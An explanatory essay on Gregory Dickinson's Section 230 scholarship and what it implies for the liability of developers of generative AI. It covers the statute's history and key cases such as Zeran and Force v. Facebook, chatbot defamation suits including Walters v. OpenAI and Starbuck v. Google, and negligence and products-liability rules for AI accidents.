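# Gregory M. Dickinson on Section 230 and liability for generative AI outputs

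## What does Section 230 protect, and how does Dickinson think courts stretched it?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a United States statute of 1996, shields online services from lawsuits over material that other people post on them. A website with a comments section, for example, does not have to answer in court for every libel a commenter writes. In 1996 Congress did not face the question of whether a company gets the same protection when its own generative AI system, such as ChatGPT, produces the harmful words. Gregory M. Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, has spent much of his career studying the statute's limits. His work bears on that question, on when AI developers should be liable for harmful output, and on whether legislators should write new rules for them.

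Dickinson is an assistant professor of law and, by courtesy, of computer science. His CV lists a computer science degree from 2006 and a year as a programmer before Harvard Law School. He first argued for a narrower immunity in a 2010 student note, *An Interpretive Framework for Narrower Immunity Under Section 230*. His fullest history of the law is in *Section 230: A Juridical History* (Dickinson, 2025). It is mostly about newspapers, message boards, marketplaces and social media, so applying it to chatbots takes some inference.

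### The text

Section 230's key provision, paragraph (c)(1), prohibits treating anyone who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider."

Section 230 defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online. An interactive computer service is, roughly, any service, system or software provider that gives many users access to a server. Congress wrote this second definition broadly, and it includes makers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or that filter, search, organize or translate it.

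The word "another" limits Section 230's protection to content that someone else provided. A newspaper that posts its own reporter's story is the content provider for that story, so Section 230 gives it no defense. For the comments underneath, the readers are the content providers and the newspaper is only the service. The phrase "in whole or in part" complicates this by allowing two parties to be responsible for the same words.

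Paragraph (c)(2) separately protects services that remove, in good faith, material they consider obscene, violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Section 230 does not block federal criminal prosecutions, intellectual property claims, claims under communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain sex-trafficking claims. It overrides inconsistent state law, which accounts for most of its effect because defamation and negligence are state-law claims.

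Dickinson reads these provisions as dividing the online world into three groups. Content providers resemble traditional authors and publishers. Services, such as CompuServe in the 1990s or Comcast today, give people access to what the content providers make, and users read it. Blame is easy to assign under this division, because whoever wrote the content is responsible for any wrong in it.

### Libel law before the internet

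Dickinson traces Congress's idea of excusing intermediaries to the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. A plaintiff in a defamation suit must show that the defendant published something defamatory about her to at least one other person. Judges traditionally counted every repetition as a new publication, so whoever passed a libel along was as liable as the person who started it, even with no reason to suspect that it was false. This is called strict liability, or liability without fault.

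The rule may have discouraged gossip, but it worked poorly for newspapers once they began printing stories the Associated Press sent by telegraph. A local paper could not practically check reports of distant events. In *Layne v. Tribune Co.* (1933), a Florida court reasoned that no newspaper could vouch for every item and still print the news promptly. Courts elsewhere split at first but later accepted this reasoning. Under the resulting "wire service defense," the AP remained liable for a libel it had written, while a paper that reprinted the story was liable only if it had been careless or worse.

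Judges later extended the defense to radio and television, and it took on a more general name, conduit liability. Someone who merely transmits another person's words is liable only if at fault, for instance by knowingly passing on defamatory words. Some courts applied the rule even to companies that did a little editing. The Supreme Court added a constitutional reason for the rule, which was that strict liability would reduce the public's access to speech that the First Amendment protects.

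*Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991) extended this body of law to online services. CompuServe carried a newsletter called Rumorville, which had described a competitor as a "start-up scam." The competitor's developer, Cubby, sued both CompuServe and the newsletter's author. The court treated CompuServe as a distributor, like a library or newsstand, and ruled in its favor because it neither knew nor had reason to know what the newsletter said.

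Four years later a New York trial judge reached the opposite result on different facts. An anonymous user of Prodigy's "Money Talk" board had accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family-oriented service, used software to screen posts for offensive language, and let its "board leaders" delete messages. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, Ain (1995) agreed with *Cubby* that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but held that Prodigy's choice to exercise editorial control had made it a publisher. Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. Ain responded to the worry that services would now stop moderating by saying that the market would presumably pay for a controlled service and the legal risk that came with it.

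Dickinson describes the court as holding Prodigy liable, which slightly overstates the ruling. Ain granted only partial summary judgment, on whether Prodigy was a publisher and whether the board leader was its agent. That autumn the brokerage agreed to drop its $200 million suit, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP) noted in *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). The ruling still created a perverse incentive, because a service that moderated nothing was now safer from liability than one that tried to moderate.

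Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden introduced a bill to fix this a little over a month after the ruling. Senator James Exon was already working on the Communications Decency Act, which criminalized knowingly making indecent material available to minors. Cox and Wyden also wanted to protect children, but they proposed to do it by removing the legal penalty for services that chose to screen content. Congress passed both measures together in 1996. The Supreme Court struck down most of Exon's part the following year, leaving little except Section 230, the Cox-Wyden measure, which had attracted almost no debate.

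Dickinson says Congress sided with *Cubby* against *Stratton Oakmont*, but that can't be all it did. Rozenshtein (2023) points out in *Interpreting the ambiguities of Section 230* that Congress could have undone *Stratton Oakmont* simply by forbidding courts to treat a service as a publisher because it moderates. The sentence Congress passed has no such limit. Cox and Wyden have since confirmed that they meant to go further, but Congress left the courts to decide how much further.

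### Three steps to a broad immunity

Dickinson objects that judges answered that question the same way each time. In *Toward Textual Internet Immunity*, Dickinson (2022) called them the statute's "true creators." He described their expansion of the statute in two steps in that essay and in three in the 2025 article.

Courts first extended the immunity to services that made no effort to moderate. They reasoned that paragraph (c)(1) is unqualified and does not mention screening, and they treated promoting free expression and internet growth as a separate purpose of the law. This reading fits poorly with the provision's heading, which refers to protection for "Good Samaritan" blocking of offensive material. Judge Frank Easterbrook observed that it leaves services indifferent to what they carry, since they escape liability whether or not they take precautions. Dickinson made a related point in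 2010, arguing that if (c)(1) already protects everyone, (c)(2) seems redundant.

Dickinson nonetheless calls the courts' version "not an impossible reading." He thinks another reading is perhaps more plausible. It makes (c)(2) the main provision and treats (c)(1) as restating the old principle that merely giving access to someone else's words does not make you their publisher. The drafting history gives this reading some support. In the original Cox-Wyden bill, the words that now form (c)(1) came directly after the "Good Samaritan" heading and were not a separate paragraph.

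Courts next extended immunity to services that know about the unlawful material. The leading case began six days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, when someone posted a hoax advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's home telephone number in Seattle. Zeran called AOL repeatedly, but more postings followed, and by the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. His lawyers argued that Section 230 ruled out only a publisher's strict liability, and that AOL could still be liable as a distributor because he had told it about the messages.

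Wilkinson (1997), in *Zeran v. America Online*, rejected this for the federal appeals court on two grounds. First, he reasoned that publication is an element of every defamation claim, so a distributor is one kind of publisher and the statute's word covers both. Second, if notice created liability, every complaint would require an investigation, a legal judgment and a quick decision about whether to leave the message up, which would be an "impossible burden" with so many postings. Since a service would risk liability for keeping a message but not for deleting it, the easy course would be to delete whatever anyone complained about. Dickinson and others call this the heckler's veto, because one person can silence another by filing an unverified complaint. Wilkinson also thought that notice liability would discourage screening, because a service that looked for bad posts would acquire the knowledge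 that made it liable.

Dickinson accepts that the text permits this result, since (c)(1) contains no limit based on what the defendant knew. He thinks "publisher" should most likely have kept its narrower common-law sense, which distinguishes publishers from distributors and conduits. Rozenshtein adds that the *Stratton Oakmont* court, whose decision Congress was answering, had treated publishers and distributors as separate categories. He also doubts that a Congress which had just voted for criminal penalties on indecent material was eager to keep government out of the medium. But he concedes that Wilkinson's point about screening is a good one and the best argument for interpreting the law to bar distributor liability.

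The practical argument in *Zeran* seems stronger than the argument about wording. But it rests on particular facts about hosting: strangers write an enormous number of messages, and the host loses little by deleting them.

Under older law, defendants who knew about a harmful statement were more likely to be liable for it. Dickinson's student note discusses a General Motors employee who sued after an insulting rhyme about him stayed on a factory wall for eight months. The appeals court held that the company had adopted the words as its own. Dickinson argued in 2010 that this kind of liability, and liability for conspiring with an author, should have survived Section 230.

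Finally, courts extended the immunity beyond publishing, which Dickinson in 2022 called the more worrisome development. Plaintiffs had begun to sue over the design of apps and services that allegedly helped criminals do business. These claims resemble product-defect or conspiracy cases more than libel suits, but courts often dismissed them, reasoning that the harm involved third-party content and that liability would interfere with a service's "traditional editorial functions." In *Doe v. Backpage.com* (2016), three girls whose traffickers had advertised them on Backpage alleged that the company had deliberately built its site to help traffickers. The First Circuit held Backpage immune because the advertisements came from someone else. Congress responded with the 2018 exception for sex trafficking.

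Here Dickinson thinks the courts lost sight of their own reasons. As he sees it, the immunity's core purpose is to spare services the crushing burden of reviewing everything their users post, which he calls the content-moderation burden. Neither of the worries behind *Zeran* applies to a claim that an app should have had a safer design, because such a claim doesn't require anyone to review posts and can't be used to silence another speaker. Dickinson describes the courts' choices at every stage as textually defensible, if questionable, but he offers a specific textual defense only for the two earlier moves. For this one, he mainly reports that courts sometimes ignored the distinction.

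Not every court stretched Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a negligent-design claim over Snapchat to proceed in a case about selfies taken while driving recklessly. More recently, the same court weakened the statute's procedural protection. In its August decision in *California v. Meta*, it held that a company denied Section 230 immunity cannot appeal that denial immediately, so a service may now have to fight a long lawsuit before it learns whether the statute protected it. Cope (2026) criticizes the decision in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*.

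### Creator or conduit

Dickinson sees a problem with categories underlying the individual rulings. Despite the three camps, courts decide Section 230 cases by asking whether the defendant created the content, in which case it can be liable, or merely conveyed it, in which case it is immune. He thinks this distinction works well for online newspapers, video streaming and web hosts, which descend from print and broadcasting, but poorly for businesses that do something else.

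Section 230 treats a company as either a creator or a conduit, but Dickinson argues that some companies are neither. One example is a company that designs an app that teenagers predictably misuse to meet sexual predators or to photograph themselves at high speed. "Realistically it is neither, but Section 230 has no third option," he writes. Amazon could be a conduit for other sellers' listings or the creator of its own storefront, and courts have disagreed about whether it is immune when a third party's product is defective. A telehealth company that markets pills which outside physicians then prescribe is also hard to classify, as are social media companies whose algorithms choose what users see. The Second Circuit held in 2019 that Facebook's algorithms did not make it an author of the content they selected, while in 2024 the Third Circuit treated TikTok's selections as the company's own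 speech.

Many of these are what Dickinson calls hybrid wrongs, in which a user's content and the service's own conduct combine to cause the harm. Courts that ask only who wrote the content will overlook the service's part in the harm, even where the service knew what would happen.

The early judges wanted to protect a young industry, and Dickinson says they succeeded. But he criticizes them for settling the doctrine in the 1990s and 2000s without enough nuance for the changes that "smartphones, AI, and the gig economy" would bring. He names AI in that list but never says in the article whether a company that runs a chatbot is a creator, a conduit or neither.

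## Is a chatbot's answer "information provided by another"?

Dickinson does not answer this question in his main articles. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) analyzes chatbots' false and damaging statements about people under defamation law. In that discussion, he mentions Section 230 only in a footnote, where he calls it the modern analogue of the wire service defense. The footnoted sentence mentions words "generated by code" alongside words copied from a wire service. He argues that defamation law can handle both, but he doesn't say who "provided" the generated words.

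His handbook chapters don't obviously fill the gap. The abstract of *Section 230 and Social Media Immunity* (2025), which the torts scholar Christopher Robinette posted online, covers platforms' algorithms and design choices but not generative AI. Dickinson's CV lists another chapter, *Limitation of Intermediary Liability Under Section 230*, as forthcoming in 2026. His 2025 history offers only weak evidence that he thinks the immunity covers generative AI. He writes there that a Senate bill would "revoke" the immunity for claims based on generative AI tools, which implies that the immunity already exists, but he was summarizing a bill whose own title refers to waiving immunity.

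Dickinson's general account of the statute still suggests an answer, but applying it to chatbots in this way requires inferences he has not made himself.

### Hybrid wrongs

Dickinson's leading example of a hybrid wrong is the Backpage case, but *Force v. Facebook* (2019) is more relevant to AI because it concerned software that chose what users saw. Relatives of victims of terrorist attacks in Israel sued Facebook under the Antiterrorism Act, which allows suits against those who give terrorists "material support." They alleged that Facebook's friend suggestions had connected prospective terrorists with like-minded people, and that its newsfeed had detected the attackers' leanings and sent them more terrorist content.

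Dickinson explains that without Section 230, the case would have depended on whether this help amounted to material support. The Second Circuit instead focused on publishing. It decided that the suit treated Facebook as the publisher of other people's posts, and that choosing posts by algorithm did not make Facebook their author. Judge Robert Katzmann objected in a separate opinion. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything you and another author have published, then phones to say that the two of you would get along. You might call this person a matchmaker, he wrote, but not the publisher of the other author's work. Dickinson likewise objects that a test built around authorship forces judges into "linguistic knots" when the alleged wrong has little to do with publishing.

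A chatbot that invents a criminal record differs from Facebook's software in *Force*, which selected posts that other people had already written. No third party wrote the invented record, so the wrong isn't a hybrid of third-party content and the company's own conduct.

Dickinson's category fits better when the user contributes something harmful. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* opens with Grok, the xAI chatbot that generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. If a user supplies a photograph and asks for such an image, the user and the system both help produce it. A court that must label xAI either a creator or a conduit will overlook one of those contributions.

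### The 2021 proposal

Dickinson (2021), in *Rebooting Internet Immunity*, proposed asking what it would take to prevent the harm, instead of who wrote the content. He would keep the present wording of paragraph (c)(1) and add a condition to the end, so that the immunity would apply only "in any action in which prevention of the alleged harm would require" the service, or a user of it, "to review and moderate information provided by another information content provider."

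Yelp would still win a case like *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), in which a locksmith sued over two negative reviews, because Yelp could have prevented the harm only by checking whether its customers' reviews were true. By contrast, a claim that an app needed a safer design could proceed. If a plaintiff had several theories, the court would decide which could go ahead. Dickinson's example is an app that connects patients with outside physicians. A patient harmed by bad advice could sue the company for failing to verify the physician's license, but not for failing to review the advice.

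Dickinson left the company's knowledge out of the test, partly to avoid a heckler's veto and partly because reviewing even the flagged posts would be a significant burden.

He published this proposed amendment, which Congress has not adopted, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It is still his clearest statement of which claims the immunity should cover.

### One question, three sources of error

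Under the existing statute, a company has no immunity for content it is responsible for "in whole or in part." Every website contributes something to what it displays, so courts usually apply the material contribution test to decide how much is too much. The Ninth Circuit applied it in 2008 to Roommates.com, a housing site that required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. The Sixth Circuit explained in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014) that a material contribution means "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful," not merely doing what is necessary to display that content.

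Dickinson thinks this is the wrong question. In his view, ordinary state or federal law should decide whether a defendant contributed enough to be liable, and Section 230 should block only claims that would impose a moderation burden. That describes his proposed amendment, but it is harder to reconcile with the current text, because a judge can't apply the words "in part" without considering the defendant's contribution.

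The following hypothetical applies these tests but is not Dickinson's. Someone asks a chatbot who Ellen Marsh is, and it falsely replies that she has a conviction for fraud.

**The model invented the conviction.** The user typed only a name, and no document contained the claim. The false conviction makes the answer defamatory, and the developer's system produced it, so the developer fails the material contribution test and loses Section 230 protection. The developer can't claim that the model is the other content provider, because the statutory definition covers only a "person or entity," and the law currently treats an AI model as neither. Dickinson's amendment would also deny protection, because the developer could have prevented the harm by changing how the model works or how it checks its own answers, without reviewing anything provided by someone else.

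**The model repeated a false news story.** If the chatbot searches the web and quotes a newspaper article reporting the conviction, the newspaper provided the information and the developer resembles a search engine. A faithful summary should get the same treatment, since it adds nothing to the libel and the statute expressly covers tools that "digest" content. Dickinson's amendment would also make the developer immune, because avoiding this harm would mean checking the newspaper's facts. Given his reasons for ignoring what the developer knows, it would apparently stay immune even after Marsh complained. But if the article said only that prosecutors had charged her, and the chatbot changed that to a conviction, the developer's system supplied the false part.

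**The model restated what the user told it.** The user says that Marsh is a convicted fraudster and asks for a short biography. Both tests favor immunity, because the user provided the falsehood and the developer could have caught it only by policing what people type. If the chatbot adds a court, a date and a prison sentence, those details come from the chatbot. Dickinson's amendment might also let Marsh argue that the product should not have embellished an unverified accusation.

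Many real errors will fall between these versions. Glyn Moody describes one, from a Munich court case, in Techdirt's *Liability stories*. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, had falsely tied two publishers to scams by mixing them up with other, disreputable companies. The connections appeared in none of the linked sources. The court treated the summary as Google's own content and issued a temporary injunction. German law has no equivalent of Section 230's broad wording, so the ruling is only a comparison, but the same facts would look a lot like invention under the material contribution test.

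By contrast, in an older American case, *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), the Sixth Circuit held Google immune for a search preview that ran a man's name together with text about a child-indecency case from a neighboring entry. Google had only excerpted existing text, while a chatbot that writes a new sentence linking the man to the case has done more. A court could reasonably treat that difference as decisive.

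Proving where a falsehood came from will also be a problem, because one that the model absorbed in training may be very hard to trace to any source, unlike one from a retrieved article, which leaves a link. Dickinson wanted a test that judges could often apply from the complaint alone or after limited discovery, which looks optimistic for chatbots.

His wording also leaves a gap that matters more for chatbots than for Yelp. Some redesign could prevent almost any chatbot error. The system could, for instance, name its source or refuse to discuss private people's criminal records. If Marsh can avoid the immunity by proposing such a change, developers will have little protection even when their chatbots repeat a newspaper's mistake. If she proposes that the system fact-check the articles it retrieves, her claim sounds like a demand to review other people's content, although software would do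 the reviewing. The physician example shows that Dickinson would separate these theories, but it doesn't show how he would classify automated checks.

### The argument over immunity

Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the issue in February 2023, during the Supreme Court's argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations of terrorist videos. He suggested that when software writes poetry or polemics, it goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing or digesting content, and so falls outside the statute's protection. He offered this as an assumption while questioning a lawyer, and the Court later decided the case without interpreting Section 230. His remark indicates how one justice reads the text, but it is not precedent.

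*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) reports that the statute's two drafters, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, share Gorsuch's doubt. A drafter's statement 27 years later isn't good evidence of what Congress meant in 1996. But the statute's text supports Cox's view, since a company that helps create content is responsible for it at least "in part."

Eugene Volokh, the law professor on whose libel articles Dickinson relies, adds a practical objection. The victim of a user's post can in principle sue the user when the website is immune, but has nobody to sue if a developer is immune for something its model made up. This fits Dickinson's history, since the wire service defense still left the victim free to sue the Associated Press. In practice, the right to sue the author is often of little use. Kenneth Zeran complained that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify the person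 who posted his telephone number. Still, a statute that moves liability onto the author is easier to defend than one that removes it.

Jess Miers, a legal scholar who supports immunity, argues that a chatbot's output derives from users' prompts and from training data that third parties created. This argument is good when the chatbot summarizes an article or rewords a user's claim. It is much weaker when the chatbot invents a fact, because human authors also work from questions and sources that other people supply, and a reporter who misreads a court file is still the author of the mistake.

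*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* takes the middle position that whether a chatbot's answer counts as information provided by another may depend on how developers design their systems to be harmless and trustworthy. That could encourage developers to extract passages rather than rewrite them, even when rewriting would make the answer safer, because a system that only extracts has a better claim to immunity. A court that counted every safety measure as authorship would bring back something like the *Stratton Oakmont* penalty for screening.

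### Does the volume of answers matter?

A popular chatbot writes far more messages a day than Prodigy's users did, so a developer could argue that the moderation burden has returned on a larger scale.

Dickinson's reasoning doesn't support that argument for invented statements. He is concerned with the burden of reviewing what other people post, and his proposed text uses the phrase "information provided by another" twice. A developer held responsible for its own system's statements is closer to a manufacturer with high sales. Dickinson observed in 2021 that retailers, manufacturers and publishers deal with millions of people without a Section 230 defense. Unlike AOL, the developer can also change the system that writes the messages. One change may prevent many similar errors without anyone reading each answer.

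The worry about censorship still applies to chatbots, but less strongly. A developer that fears lawsuits might make its chatbot refuse to discuss real people, or block a true statement because a politician complained. Users would then lose information, even though no other speaker's post is removed. Brown (2026) warns in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* that excluding generative AI from Section 230 could hold back innovation and cut consumers off from useful tools.

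Litigation costs are a more serious concern. On his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh sets out the argument that successful claims will attract weaker ones, and companies will have to fight each one at great expense even when they win. Juries may also wrongly decide that a safer design was feasible. Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *Section 230 stories*, considers the early dismissal of bogus cases the statute's true benefit.

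Dickinson accepts that cheap dismissals are valuable, but he doesn't think losing them should block reform unless someone shows that online companies deserve special treatment and are uniquely unable to pay. The largest AI developers would struggle to show that. A small company that builds a product on someone else's model might have a better case.

### What courts have done

The rulings so far mostly concern platforms that use AI on material from advertisers or users. *The Pipe Not the Posts*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell, describes three rulings from the federal district court for Northern California. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (December 2024), the court held that using generative AI to moderate content did not strip X of its immunity, and it found no authority for the view that Section 230 excludes platforms that use AI.

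The same court was less willing to apply Section 230 where AI may have changed the content. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his likeness, and the judge refused to dismiss the case on Section 230 grounds at the pleading stage. *Bouck v. Meta* followed in March 2026. Crowell reads both decisions to mean that using generative AI to enhance or revise content, particularly advertising, might fall outside Section 230. Neither decision is a final ruling that Meta lost its immunity or is liable.

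These results are consistent with the material contribution test, since software that removes a post doesn't help make it unlawful, while software that rewrites an advertisement could. The results don't settle whether Section 230 applies when a chatbot writes the whole answer, and *Operational Agency* (2026) still describes the statute's application to generative AI as contested.

Some defendants have avoided the question. According to reports in October 2025, Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had not raised Section 230 in its defense against a suit over a teenager's suicide. The company relied on the First Amendment instead, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss most of the claims. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that many early suits over conversational AI rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230.

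Chatbot libel cases are also moving forward. In July 2026, Google lost its bid to end a suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Google must now defend what its system wrote, though allowing the suit to continue does not by itself establish that Section 230 is unavailable to the company.

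## When should a developer be liable for false or harmful output?

Even when Section 230 doesn't protect a developer, the person suing must still prove a legal wrong. Ellen Marsh would have to show that the chatbot's answer about her was defamation under state law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson argues that ordinary law already gives judges what they need to decide cases like hers and cases about accidents caused by AI systems.

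### Two routes to a libel claim

Dickinson thinks libel by machine is not a new kind of wrong, because defamation law never required the defendant to have written anything. He writes that "it is culpability and publication, not human authorship, that ground the tort." Someone commits the tort by publishing a defamatory statement, or continuing to publish it, with the required state of mind, which today usually means at least negligence about whether the statement is true.

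In *Southern Bell v. Coastal Transmission Service*, a 1983 Georgia case, a telephone directory printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear," as "Get it in rear." Dickinson cites the case to show that a mechanical production error can support a libel claim.

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh extends the reasoning about misprints to chatbots. He argues that a company's false statement can be defamatory whether its employees erred in writing the text or in building the technology that produces it. The careless act may therefore come months before the libel, when engineers design the system, and none of them needs to have heard of the victim.

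Dickinson concludes that a developer is liable if a defective product design caused the libel. Even if the design was sound, the developer is liable if it learns of the defamatory output and keeps publishing it despite a chance to correct it. He bases this duty to correct on another Volokh article, *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (2021), which compares a libel left online to graffiti that an owner leaves up after learning its content. Dickinson's student note included an earlier case of this kind, the insulting rhyme on the General Motors factory wall.

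Dickinson gives two leading examples of chatbot libel. ChatGPT stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Meta's Llama model stated that Robby Starbuck had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware in April 2025, alleging that the company had refused to correct the record. Meta settled that August, before any court had ruled on the claim.

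Both men are awkward examples for the design route because, under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure in the United States must prove "actual malice," meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Dickinson acknowledges in a footnote that the required fault varies with the subject and the target, but he omits this from his summary of the two routes. An American mayor in Hood's position couldn't win by showing that a careless design produced the libel. The design route is therefore mainly useful to private people like Marsh, while public figures will usually need to prove that the developer knew about the falsehood.

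### What counts as a better design?

Dickinson treats a design as sound if "no superior product design was available" when the developer made it. The test works well for a ladder, because an expert can point to a stronger rung, but it is harder to apply to language models, which all sometimes make things up. If "superior" means making fewer mistakes overall, every developer except the one with the most accurate model would be liable for all its model's libels, including those that the most accurate model would also have produced. A better test would require the plaintiff to identify a specific, affordable change that would probably have prevented the falsehood about her.

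Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights advocate, had no such evidence. In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, and ChatGPT falsely told him that Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia trial court, rejected this argument and granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ended the case without a trial. She reasoned that holding OpenAI liable on that basis would amount to strict liability, not negligence.

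According to the order quoted in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the internet law scholar Eric Goldman, Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done and did not rebut an expert who called OpenAI's precautions "industry-leading." Goldman worries about that kind of evidence because OpenAI is big enough to set its own industry standard, which smaller companies may not meet.

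Dickinson's history of elevators contains a partial answer. In early elevator law, an industry's custom was evidence of reasonable care but never conclusive proof, and he quotes Judge Learned Hand's remark that a whole trade may lag in adopting new devices. On that principle, a plaintiff with a good expert could argue that every leading AI developer had been careless.

Cason gave two other reasons for her decision, and Tedone (2026), in *AI one year on*, describes all three as independent. Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen OpenAI's warnings, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Because the decision had separate grounds in meaning, fault and damages, it is a poor guide to cases where only one of them is in dispute. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* calls the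 grounds narrow and lists harder cases, such as those where users don't know that chatbots invent things or companies ignore repeated warnings.

The reliance on warnings could undo much of Dickinson's first route, and his discussion of defamation doesn't address warnings. Goldman notes that if a disclaimer is enough to defeat liability, there is nothing left to litigate. But a disclaimer warns the reader of an answer and doesn't protect the person described in it if the reader believes the answer anyway. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the Munich court that ruled on Google's AI Overviews was not persuaded by the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

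A suit by Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, offers a better test of the design route. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the company noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling contracts. Some said they had read in Google search results that Wolf River had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River filed its complaint in March 2025, and the case later moved from state to federal court.

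Wolf River alleges that none of the pages Google cited contained the accusation. If so, its lawyers can propose a specific alternative in which the system checks that the cited page supports a damaging sentence about a named business before displaying it. This check would slow the product down, suppress some true statements, and miss errors in the cited page itself. A jury can weigh those drawbacks against the lost contracts, much as it would in a case about a machine's safety guard. Unlike Walters, Wolf River also claims a concrete financial loss.

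### What must a developer do after a complaint?

A chatbot's libel can't be removed from one place, the way graffiti can be painted over, because the model writes a new answer each time someone asks and may word it differently. Deleting one answer doesn't stop the model from repeating the libel in another conversation. Dickinson requires "an opportunity to correct the error," but he doesn't say how thorough the correction must be.

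Starbuck's second suit, against Google, raises this problem. In December 2023 he complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Two months later she told him she had tried and failed to help, and had resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI produced between August 14 and October 17 of that year, including invented rape accusations and an invented guilty plea after a shooting.

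Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the July decision that let the suit proceed, Adams (2026) found no binding authority that required him to do so in a complaint. She thought it possible that the letters, which neither side had given the court, had identified the same statements and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but did nothing. Starbuck may be able to prove this after discovery, when the parties exchange evidence.

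The contents of the letters will matter a great deal. The claim that Starbuck joined the Capitol riot appears four times in his list, on different days in August. If he had told Google about that claim, each repetition looks like a failure to correct a known error. The shooting story is different because a developer can't predict from a complaint about one false claim which false claim the model will produce next. However, a long series of such complaints involving the same person is good evidence of a design flaw.

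A developer can respond by blocking all answers about the person, which works but also hides true information and affects other people with the same name. It can retrain the model, which is very expensive and not guaranteed to work. It can also filter answers for the substance of the false claim, so that paraphrases are caught too. Dickinson's rule seems most workable if a specific, credible complaint obliges the developer to add this kind of filter promptly and test that it works. Holding the developer liable because a single paraphrase got past a serious effort would bring back the strict liability that Cason rejected.

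The Munich case against Google suggests that formal warnings don't always get false output corrected. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, a search made after two publishers had sent Google a legal warning still produced an answer similar in substance to the earlier ones.

Notice also raises the problem of whose knowledge counts. When an institution libels a public figure, the plaintiff must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. At a newspaper these are the reporter and editors, but nobody reads a chatbot's sentence before the user does. Adams noted the "dearth of caselaw" on this point and declined to assume that Google's lawyers weren't among the responsible people. Judges can take the question from existing law, as Dickinson would say, but they will find little help there in answering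 it.

The ruling supports few broader conclusions. At this stage, Delaware courts ask only whether the plaintiff could possibly succeed, a lower bar than the federal one, and Google had assumed for its motion that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams also credited the AI's statements that it had shown falsehoods about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him, though a system that invents criminal records could have invented these claims too. She found Starbuck's described fears of an attack on his family sufficient for damages for now, under either Delaware or Tennessee law. Still, she resolved the motion using established defamation cases, even though the statements had no human author.

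### When AI causes physical harm

Dickinson makes the same argument about accidents. If a self-driving car crashes because of flawed programming, the manufacturer is liable for a defective product. If a driver uses a partly automated car carelessly, ordinary negligence law applies to the driver.

Dickinson concedes that fault is harder to prove in some accidents. Suppose a car swerves to avoid an obstacle that doesn't exist and hits another vehicle. The cause might be a coding choice, the training data or an unforeseeable interaction between subsystems, and investigators may never find out which. A victim who must prove a particular mistake will then lose, even if it seems obvious that somebody made one.

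Tort law compensates people who have been wronged, and Dickinson observes that many accident victims have not been. For these victims, he considers private insurance more efficient than liability without fault, since drivers and patients already rely on such insurance.

Dickinson says courts could also return to a stricter form of products liability for AI systems that physically injure their users or bystanders. Judges developed it in the mid-twentieth century because victims had trouble proving what had gone wrong inside a factory. Under the stricter rule, which still applies to manufacturing defects such as a hidden crack in a bottle, the maker is liable however careful it was. For design defects, the law has moved back toward negligence, and plaintiffs usually have to show that a reasonable alternative was available.

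An older doctrine, res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), lets a court infer carelessness from the kind of accident that happened. In the classic case, from the 1860s, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a pedestrian. Barrels don't usually fall from windows unless someone has been careless, so it was up to the dealer to show that he hadn't been. Dickinson points to the litigation over Toyotas that accelerated suddenly. A federal judge let the claims go forward even though the plaintiff's expert couldn't identify the software bug.

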